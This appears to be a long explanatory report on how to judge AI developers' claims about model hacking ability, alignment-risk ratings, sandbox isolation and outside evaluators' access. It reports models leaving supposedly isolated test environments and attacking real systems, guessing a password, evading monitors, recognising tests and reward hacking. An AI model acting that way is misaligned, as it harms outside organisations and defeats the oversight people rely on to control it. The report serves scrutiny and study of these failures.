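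By May 22, developers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), Bruce Schneier, a prominent security expert, called the data "fishy" and objected to Anthropic's attitude of "trust us". He also said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. One of his readers replied that, without the withheld data, Schneier couldn't know that either. Withholding the evidence makes the claim hard for outsiders to confirm or refute.

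Anthropic said that most of the reported flaws were still within the 90-day period, that some developers fix flaws without announcing it, and that maintainers had too much work. Some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly. A low number of fixes is therefore weak evidence that the reported flaws weren't real. Anthropic describes patches on its disclosure dashboard as a more reliable but slower measure of impact than its count of true positives.

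In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck checked the ledger in which Anthropic lists its disclosures. Of 26,153 findings, 2,736 had reached the ledger:

| Status in the ledger | Findings |
|---|---|
| Fixed | 202 |
| Withdrawn or duplicate | 247 |
| Reported, no confirmed repair | 2,096 |
| Not yet reported | 191 |

Garrity doubted Anthropic's claimed precision, by then 91.4%, because more findings had been withdrawn or marked as duplicates than fixed. A more generous reading is possible, because withdrawn and duplicate findings make up 9% of the whole ledger, about what we would expect from Anthropic's figure. They make up 55% of the cases that have reached an outcome, but that share is probably too pessimistic, because withdrawing a report usually takes less time than repairing a program. We won't know which reading is closer until the 2,096 open cases are resolved.

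Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is harder to dismiss. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may understate the severity of flaws in their own software, but the outside firms had also lowered many of Claude's ratings. Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 repaired flaws while the ledger showed 202. He nevertheless called AI tools "incredibly valuable" for finding vulnerabilities.

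### On the trend or ahead of it

In the model's system card, Anthropic claimed "a striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport looked at one cybersecurity benchmark, where the score rose from 66.6% to 83.1%, and saw solid but incremental progress. But the model also failed about half as often, so we can't tell from these scores whether "leap" is justified.

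In May, Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, responded to alarm about a graph from METR, a non-profit that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Crediting the writer Ramez Naam, Marcus pointed out that Mythos was not off the existing trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a measure of general ability. The research organisation Epoch AI, which produces that index, later built another from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Mythos Preview was well ahead of the trend:

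| Measure | Position of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Epoch's index of general ability | Near the trend, according to Marcus and Naam |
| METR's software tasks | Including it changes the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4 months |
| AI Security Institute's short cyber tasks | Well above the trend |
| Epoch's cybersecurity index | About 7 months ahead (90% interval 3 to 13) |

Marcus was right about general ability, but Anthropic's boldest claims were about hacking, and the model came out ahead on both cyber measures. Both measures have weaknesses. Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest tasks every time, so the tasks could no longer measure its limits. Epoch's result depends heavily on one benchmark that Anthropic created and two that it supported, though also on the institute's simulated networks. Epoch put GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1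 to 5 months that overlaps the interval for Mythos Preview.

Some of the disagreement came from people testing different versions. Epoch explains that several early comparisons used a preliminary version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's members received a stronger one.

A model can be on the trend and still be dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, testified in *The AI Security Landscape* that the hacking ability of current models, including Mythos, followed a longstanding trend and posed credible risks. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every few months, a model on the trend may be able to do things that no model could do a year earlier.

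### What later evidence supported and left open

The claim about exploits has the strongest support, because tests that Anthropic did not run also support it. The evidence on finding flaws is more mixed. Epoch reported that 21 organisations disclosed 142% more high and critical vulnerabilities in April than in a typical period of 2025, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much running them.

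Epoch concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it produced fewer false positives and judged severity better. The maintainers' ratings give some reason to doubt the claim about severity. To separate the effect of the model from that of the money spent, a tester could give Mythos Preview and an older model the same programs, search software and budget. Reviewers who didn't know which model had written each report would then count the real flaws and the false positives. The tester could publish those totals without revealing any unrepaired flaws.

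The evidence also doesn't show how the model would perform against a well-defended network. The AI Security Institute plans to add active defenders to its tests. AI agents reached real organisations' systems in several incidents in 2026, but these incidents can't provide a success rate because nobody has a full count of failed attempts.

Most of the individual findings remain unchecked as well. By September, about 90% had not reached Anthropic's ledger.

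More outsiders may soon be able to run their own comparisons, because on October 6, 2026, Anthropic expanded the programme through which security professionals can apply for fewer restrictions on its models. The programme includes Claude Mythos 5.1, a successor to Mythos Preview. A good result for Mythos 5.1 would not establish that Mythos Preview could do everything Anthropic claimed in April.

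## Developers' claims that their AI systems are safe or contained

Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it thought people could do too much harm by misusing the model. A developer that does release a model has to argue that it is safe enough, for example by claiming that the model is unlikely to act against its users, that a safeguard stops people from misusing it, or that its test environment is isolated from the outside world. The claim of isolation is the easiest of these to check, yet in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that test environments they had believed to be isolated were not.

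### Anthropic's ratings of "very low" and "low" risk

Anthropic rates what it calls alignment risk, the risk that its models act against their developer's or users' intentions and so help to cause a catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published a trial version of the rating, and it has become less favourable since:

| Date | Models | Alignment risk |
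|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but "not fully negligible" |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low, unchanged since April |
| August 2026 | Those in Anthropic's general risk report | Low |
| September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | Low |

Risk ratings are easy to misread because "low" means a higher risk than "very low". In June, Anthropic had to correct a system card because the risk was given as "low" in the summary and "very low" in the full text. A low rating for catastrophic risk also doesn't mean that a model won't act against its users. It could mislead a customer or delete the wrong files without coming close to causing a catastrophe.

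Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 bases the model's risk rating on comparisons with earlier models. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, its most capable model on general release, and seemed no worse behaved. Opus 5 was also worse than Mythos Preview at carrying out forbidden side tasks without a monitor noticing. Anthropic had already rated the risk from both earlier models as very low, so it gave Opus 5 the same rating.

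The comparison is reliable only if the rating it started from is. When Anthropic rated Mythos Preview in April, it admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed a significant risk yet, but said that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Also in April, it stopped all changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems and reinstated those only after fixing them.

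Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the fullest version of the argument, which it divides into eight claims. One is that models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Another is that a model is "very unlikely" to have a severe hidden flaw that affects its behaviour in general. The argument relies heavily on this claim, because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its precautions would prevent a catastrophe if a model did have such a flaw.

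### What would change the rating

By Herley's argument, no number of months without an incident can confirm that the risk of a catastrophe is very low, nor can a minor incident refute it. But some of the claims behind the rating can be tested, and we can see how Anthropic responded when results changed.

LinuxArena, one of Anthropic's tests of covert ability, measures how often a model completes a hidden task without a monitor noticing. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well on it as Mythos Preview. Anthropic left the rating at "low", partly because it had strengthened the monitor it uses in practice. Mythos Preview had evaded the old monitor in 15% of attempts. Mythos 5.1 evaded the stronger one in 13.9% of attempts when it wrote out its reasoning first, and in 22% when it didn't. Anthropic may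 be right that its oversight was about as good as before, but it did not say in advance how high the figure would have to go to change the rating.

The rating had risen to "low" only the month before, after Anthropic learned that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic said that its arguments probably still supported a lower rating, but that it had raised the rating because it was less certain. Incidents that the safety tests had not predicted are evidence about how reliable those tests are, so The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew too sharp a contrast when it concluded that the change reflected uncertainty rather than new evidence.

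So events that the argument had not predicted raised the rating in August, but a better score on a covert ability that Anthropic was measuring did not change it in September. The rating would be easier to check if Anthropic published in advance which results would change it. Anthropic does something similar for the risk that AI will replace its research staff. It expects a model that could do this to score at least 85% on CoBench, a test based on problems whose causes its staff had already found. That figure may be wrong, but readers can compare it with the next model's score.

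Low percentages can also reassure more than they should. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5, it caught the model trying to get around restrictions or access a service without authorization in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. In one case, an early version that had been accidentally logged out of a service tried to guess the password. Anthropic saw no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own. But even a rate just under 0.01% would mean nearly 10,000 attempts in 100 million outputs, and the figure excludes any attempts the monitoring missed.

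Outsiders have checked parts of the evidence. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Opus 5 itself, while the UK's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking ability and some of its behaviour. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and the company Frontier Design among those who tested the newer model before release. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 cites outside testing to support the finding that the model can't replace Anthropic's researchers, but cites Anthropic's own risk report for the alignment rating. METR reviewed the 2025 trial version of the risk report, but outside tests of single abilities don't cover the whole argument.

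In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi praised Anthropic for revealing alarming facts it could have withheld. He took the report as mildly good news, provided Anthropic had not silently left out the worst, which outsiders cannot easily check.

### Whether a safeguard works

Anthropic's public models come with classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests. Anthropic describes getting past those on Fable 5.1 as "extremely difficult, though not impossible", based on its own attempts and those of outside testers. One success would not refute this statement, because it allows for some, so a claim that trained attackers will need more than 100 hours would be easier to refute. Defences reported as strong have often failed against attackers who adapt to them.

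A safeguard also has to be turned on. The Next Web reports that Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its filters against bioweapons were off. Testing how well a filter resists attack can't reveal whether it is on in actual use. Similarly, a score for CrowdStrike's Falcon meant little because, as NSS Labs admitted, the product's blocking features had not been enabled.

### Test environments that were not isolated

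To measure how well a model can hack, testers usually remove its safeguards and give it simulated targets inside a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to keep it away from real systems. One connection to the outside refutes the claim that a sandbox is isolated. Several developers' tests and training runs in 2026 went beyond their intended limits:

| Where it happened | What the testers had assumed | What they later observed |
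|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking tests, from January | The models had no internet access | Internet access was open, and models broke into real organisations' systems |
| An OpenAI hacking test, July | The environment was sealed and the agents were isolated | About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models |
| The AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5 | The model could use the internet without exceeding its task | The model took unauthorised actions on the live internet |
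| An OpenAI training run, September | A filter limited which outside services an agent could reach | The agent reached an outside chatbot |

The institute's test differs from the others because the institute gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. In that test, the expectation about how the model would behave was wrong.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best outside account of the attack on Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI later paused training of its most capable models.

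Anthropic's environments failed because the outside company that built them had left internet access open by mistake, so the models did not need to escape. Anthropic admitted that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Somebody could have found the mistake by trying to load an outside web page before the test began. That check would not have helped OpenAI, whose models got out through a flaw that nobody knew about.

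Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every test and to have the model look for a way out under close supervision. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" in the instructions instead of "You do not have internet access". The second wording is a claim about the environment, and when it turned out to be false, the models had reason to doubt that the systems they had reached were real.

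The number of incidents is uncertain too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three incidents. In August it discovered that this search had missed some runs with internet access, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Finding all four known incidents is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the scan didn't miss others. Even if the four were a random sample of all incidents, a search that misses half of them would still find all four about 6% of the time.

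### Blaming the environment

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. The models had repeatedly written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what they believed. Anthropic's explanation resembled the SIEM vendors' defence that the customer had misconfigured the product, although Anthropic was partly blaming itself.

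Anthropic revised that account after a closer investigation. Mythos 5 had published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and had then entered a security company's database. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. With clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased in favour of continuing, and that the company should not have made strong claims about a model's beliefs based only on what the model wrote.

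Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the two shared a name. It became much less likely to attack when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. An unreleased research model stopped on its own when it realised its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

The incidents weaken the evidence for the "very low" rating that Anthropic gave Mythos 5 in June. They do not refute it, because none was a catastrophe and the models were still attempting their assigned tasks. Anthropic acknowledged that its tests before release had shown no sign of misbehaviour this severe. One of its monitors would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors can block actions in real time, and they reliably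 caught the behaviour when the company tested them on the incidents. METR is to carry out an independent investigation.

### "Cannot rule out"

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the company's safety rules. Reuters reported this in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026).

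A statement of this kind describes the developer's evidence, although it sounds like a finding about the model. It may be true because the model almost certainly has the ability, because the tests were too easy to show whether it does, or because nobody has tested properly. To refute it, someone would have to show that the model lacks the ability whatever instructions, tools and computing time it gets.

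Anthropic's tests of research ability show how easily a test can stop being informative. It used to give models a set of "rule-out" tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not greatly speed up AI research. Opus 5 passed the threshold for top human performance on all but two. Passing doesn't show that a model can greatly speed up research, so the tasks no longer give evidence either way. Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 was below its capability threshold, mainly because staff who used the model every day did not find it close to replacing them. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is now "going on vibes".

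A precautionary rule can still make sensible use of "cannot rule out", because the rule has to settle what to do before anyone knows the answer. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the model has the dangerous ability, *L* is the loss that extra safeguards would prevent if it does, and *C* is what the safeguards cost. The safeguards are worth having if

*p* × *L* > *C*

If the harm from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards would be 50 times the burden of the safeguards, they are worth having whenever the probability that the model is dangerous is above 2%. The developer doesn't have to show that the model is dangerous, only that the probability isn't below 2%. If the model later proves harmless, the losses are a delay and some refused requests. Anthropic reasons similarly about help with known chemical and biological weapons. It finds it hard to say with full confidence whether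 Opus 5 passes the threshold for that capability, so it treats the model as if it does.

The same looseness also causes two problems. If a developer never says what would show that a model lacks the ability, the rule can add safeguards but never remove them. A company can also impress investors by hinting at an ability that it doesn't have to demonstrate. The developer can reduce both problems by naming a decisive test and a date. OpenAI did at least replace its August statement that it could not rule out the Critical level with a definite one. Twenty-five days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it classified the model as its first at that level.

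Developers can also rule out an ability on thin evidence. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, although it did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests. Anthropic's additional evidence included a harmless protein-design project that Mythos 5 attempted once and an early version of Opus 5 attempted twice. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, while Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt and none in the other. If the models were equally good and exactly one of the three attempts succeeded, there would be a one-in-three chance that it was the Mythos 5 attempt. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not repeated the experiment at scale.

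### A release that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Mark Zuckerberg said in the same month that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

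OpenAI's decision to give up a planned release of a flagship model counts against the suspicion that developers' own safety tests exist only to produce good results. It is also more convincing than a statement that the company takes safety seriously. But a report that a model failed doesn't show how strict the test was. To judge that, readers would need to know how often the model exceeded its scope, and how often GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, had done so on the same tests.

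Shelving also affects the evidence that the public sees. Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so if models that fail the tests stay unreleased, almost every published card will describe a model that its developer considered safe enough. Readers can't tell from the cards alone how often the tests lead to a rejection.

### Safetywashing

A model can do better on a safety benchmark simply because it is more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) use the title term for presenting such gains as progress in safety. They collected many language models' scores on tests of general ability and used principal component analysis to combine them into one capability score per model, weighting the tests to capture as much of the difference between models as possible. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the ranking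 by capability score.

An invented example with five models shows the calculation:

| Model | Rank in capability | Rank on benchmark A | Rank on benchmark B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 2 |

For *n* models, with *d* as the difference between a model's two ranks, the rank correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

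The rank correlation is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed. Benchmark A gets 0.9, so it mostly repeats the capability ranking. Benchmark B gets −0.3, so it must be measuring something else.

Ren and colleagues found that many popular safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and ethical judgement, behaved like benchmark A. Others did not, and more capable models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge because they knew more. A benchmark can still be useful if its scores correlate highly with general ability, since a more capable model may really be more truthful. But the developer can't credit its safety work for an improvement that a larger model would have brought anyway. Ren and colleagues recommended reporting the correlation and designing safety tests that depend less on general ability.

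Those results concern the models of 2024. More recent system cards include safety measures that do not improve with ability. Opus 5 answers factual questions more accurately overall than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but also makes slightly more false claims, which is possible if it declines to answer less often. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would show only the improvement. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on Anthropic's main test of misaligned behaviour, although it scored slightly higher on the company's index of general ability, a lead within the margin of error.

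A more direct check is to run the test on a model that should fail it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. The same model before the training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did nothing as severe. A test that measured only ability would probably not have separated two versions of one model so clearly. However, the tests were entirely simulated, with another language model supplying the results of every action.

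### Models that recognise tests

Vendors in MITRE's evaluations knew a test was coming and could tune their products for it. A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, without help from its developer, and may then behave differently than in ordinary use.

Anthropic found signs of Opus 5 recognising that it was being tested, though fewer than in some other recent models. The company tries to limit the problem by basing some tests on records of real work and using its own software and sandboxes. It thought recognition was unlikely to have undermined its conclusions about Opus 5, but its August risk report lists as a limitation that recognition "may be more prevalent than we believe". Researchers can count the cases in which a model writes that it is being tested, but they have more trouble detecting recognition that the model doesn't write down.

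People usually worry that a model will behave well because it detects that it is being watched, which inflates its safety score. The Mythos 5 case contains hints of this. When researchers questioned the model about its actions, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer. The incidents also show the opposite danger, that a model may do things it would otherwise avoid if it treats everything around it as simulated.

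This makes Anthropic's tests of its newer models hard to interpret. In a simulated copy of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Both newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. On the real internet they might notice the difference and stop, in which case the 30% figure overstates the risk. But they might also repeat the mistake of Mythos 5, which had written that it was in a simulation when it was not.

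## Who may test AI systems, and on what terms

Outsiders could check parts of Anthropic's claims about its models only because Anthropic let them. A laboratory can often buy an endpoint product for testing against the seller's wishes, as NSS Labs did with Falcon. An unreleased AI model normally runs only on computers its developer controls, so the developer decides who may test it, for how long, and often what they may publish.

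### What a tester needs

Testers need access to the right version of a model before its release. ARC, the organisation from which METR grew, tested GPT-4 before its launch in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes ARC as saying that it could not reliably judge the launched model without testing the final version and doing its own fine-tuning (further training). Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that instructions alone don't reveal. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the final candidates for launch.

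Testers also need a version of the model with the safeguards off. If a model refuses to write an exploit, the tester learns that the safeguard worked once, but not whether the model could have written the exploit. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside testers of hacking and biological risks used versions both with and without safeguards. The company also let several organisations read the models' written reasoning, which can show that a model is underperforming on purpose.

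Too little time or computing power makes a model look weaker than it is. The AI Security Institute's results for Mythos Preview were still improving when the model reached the institute's limit on text. Too little time also limits how much of the evidence investigators can read. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. If they had divided the agents' 70,000 messages and files among themselves and read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each. The researchers wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

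Information about training matters because a model may score well on a safety test either because it behaves well or because its training taught it to do well on that kind of test. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell which has happened. A tester who can read the training data and code has a better chance of telling. METR said in October 2026 that outside researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

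Finally, a tester needs to be free to publish its findings and to say what it could not check. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter setting out these needs, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked developers to give evaluators full editorial control and the same access as highly privileged employees. Developers could still remove some information, but only for a limited time and to protect interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property. Many signatories would benefit from these terms because they work for organisations that do such evaluations, but that doesn't make the terms unreasonable.

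### Who pays and who edits

The British government funds the AI Security Institute, but the institute has no legal right to test a model. It publishes selected results and has said it will withhold proprietary or security-sensitive ones.

METR relies on donations. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading developers, though it uses a significant amount of free computing from AI companies. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is enough for it to refuse developers' money, but it still needs their permission to test their models. A tester that offends a company may not get access to the next model, even if the company has never paid it anything.

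Assessors paid by a developer may also need its permission to publish. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. In 2025 it published excerpts from its contracts, which few companies do. One excerpt requires the assessor to submit its work for "review and approval in writing prior to any publication". OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpt does not limit its reasons for refusing approval. The same excerpt counts results from unreleased models as confidential information. Another makes the terms of the agreement confidential, so an assessor bound by it could not have told readers about the approval clause without permission.

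The consulting firm Accenture has a closer relationship with the company it evaluates. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for evaluations led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. The open letter advises against using evaluators that have other significant business with the developer. Accenture may still do careful work, but an unfavorable report could put its joint business with Anthropic at risk, as well as its evaluation fee.

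The main arrangements differ as follows:

| Tester | Who pays | Who chooses the tests | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | The institute | The institute selects results and holds back sensitive ones |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors | METR, within the access granted | Anthropic can require redactions but can't veto findings |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce pays its staff; OpenAI pays for computing | Transluce, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
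| Assessors under OpenAI's 2025 contracts | OpenAI, unless they decline | The assessor, within an agreed area | OpenAI must approve publication |

### METR's access at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in the company. On October 15, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models are off limits.

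Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is developing three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that specialises in biological risks, is in that tier. It is reviewing the argument Anthropic makes in the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. METR's tier can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly dispute these without revealing the redacted material.

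METR published two results three weeks later. In its review of Anthropic's section on automated research (METR, 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. A developer with a veto might well have blocked the statement about the threshold, so its publication is better evidence of METR's independence than any clause in the agreement.

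METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a commercial reason, but also a safety reason if one thinks AI is already advancing too quickly. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers would most like to see evidence of that kind. They know that METR disagrees with Anthropic on one point, but they have to trust METR about why.

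A second evaluator with the same access could reduce the need for trust without making the secrets public. If it independently reached the same conclusion, readers would have more reason to believe both evaluators, and if it reached a different one, they would know the evidence was ambiguous. The open letter asks developers to embed several organisations and let them report how their conclusions differ.

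### OpenAI's four pilots

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's pledge in September and promised evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

Three of the four assessments test OpenAI's claims about whether its models behave as intended and whether OpenAI would notice if they didn't. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The staff will examine training data and records, and run tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where a model learns from rewards, and can experiment on versions of the model saved during the run.

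Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its access in unusual detail. Its staff will have six weeks, starting in early December, to examine OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI must approve the staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But it may not publish results about internal-only models, so the public would not learn from its report if an unreleased model had behaved worse than the released ones. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

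Goodfire, by contrast, will analyse what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this work is useful but looks like contract work. He welcomed all four choices but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

Access to employees is the most disputed term. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless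 OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

A rule against publishing hearsay protects OpenAI from rumours and probably improves the report. Making employees go through their employer is harder to justify, because an employee who wants to tell an outsider about a problem may be afraid to ask first. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right, but other employees may become more cautious either way.

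OpenAI has replied to its critics that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. It expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors and says they can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Mother Jones argued that the assessments were not truly independent, and disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Still, Transluce's description supports the narrower criticism that OpenAI promised employee-like access and has so far given less than that.

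*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay makes sense for a security hole, as it did for the unrepaired flaws that Mythos Preview found, but it makes less sense for a finding that a developer's tests are unreliable, because nobody can use that to break in. In both cases, an assessor could publish the date it reported the finding to the developer, so readers know how long the model was in use with the problem.

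### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers have no agreement with a developer and use the same kind of account as the public. The terms of use for these accounts commonly forbid getting around safeguards or reverse-engineering the model. But researchers have to try to defeat a safeguard to find out whether it works, and the developer may close their account before they finish the study. CrowdStrike's ban on "any competitive analysis" similarly restricted tests of Falcon.

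*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes two protections for people who test a developer's models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. Under a legal safe harbour, the developer would promise not to sue them. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend their accounts for this work, or would at least give them a fair appeal. Researchers need both, because a developer that has promised not to sue could still stop their testing by suspending their accounts.

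In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting research on the trustworthiness of AI from the copyright rule against breaking digital locks. It reasoned that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control of their own services, not from that rule.

Developers have a serious reason for their limits on testing. When somebody tries to get instructions for a weapon out of a model, the developer usually can't tell whether that person is a researcher or a criminal, and criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted third parties, such as universities, vet researchers beforehand. This would help people at well-known institutions more than it would help the software engineer who exposed Cylance's broken samples.

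*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and another large group, draws on software security, where companies have long invited strangers to report flaws. It proposes a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, disclosure programmes that protect people who report through them, and a way to pass reports between companies. Passing reports on matters because the same trick often works on several developers' models, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the others exposed. These proposals would protect people who find problems with a released model, but wouldn't give them the unreleased versions, training data or computing power that embedded evaluators receive.

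### What laws and promises require

An auditor who reads a company's documents can discover that the company skipped a test it had promised to run, but the auditor has to test the system to discover that the company ran a test badly and got the wrong answer.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act. It can demand documents from a developer, and if these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk, but the act doesn't oblige it to test every model. The developer may have to provide access to the model, including its source code, and refusing can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's AI Office,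 which does this work for the Commission, has a contract with METR for technical help on the risk of losing control of AI.

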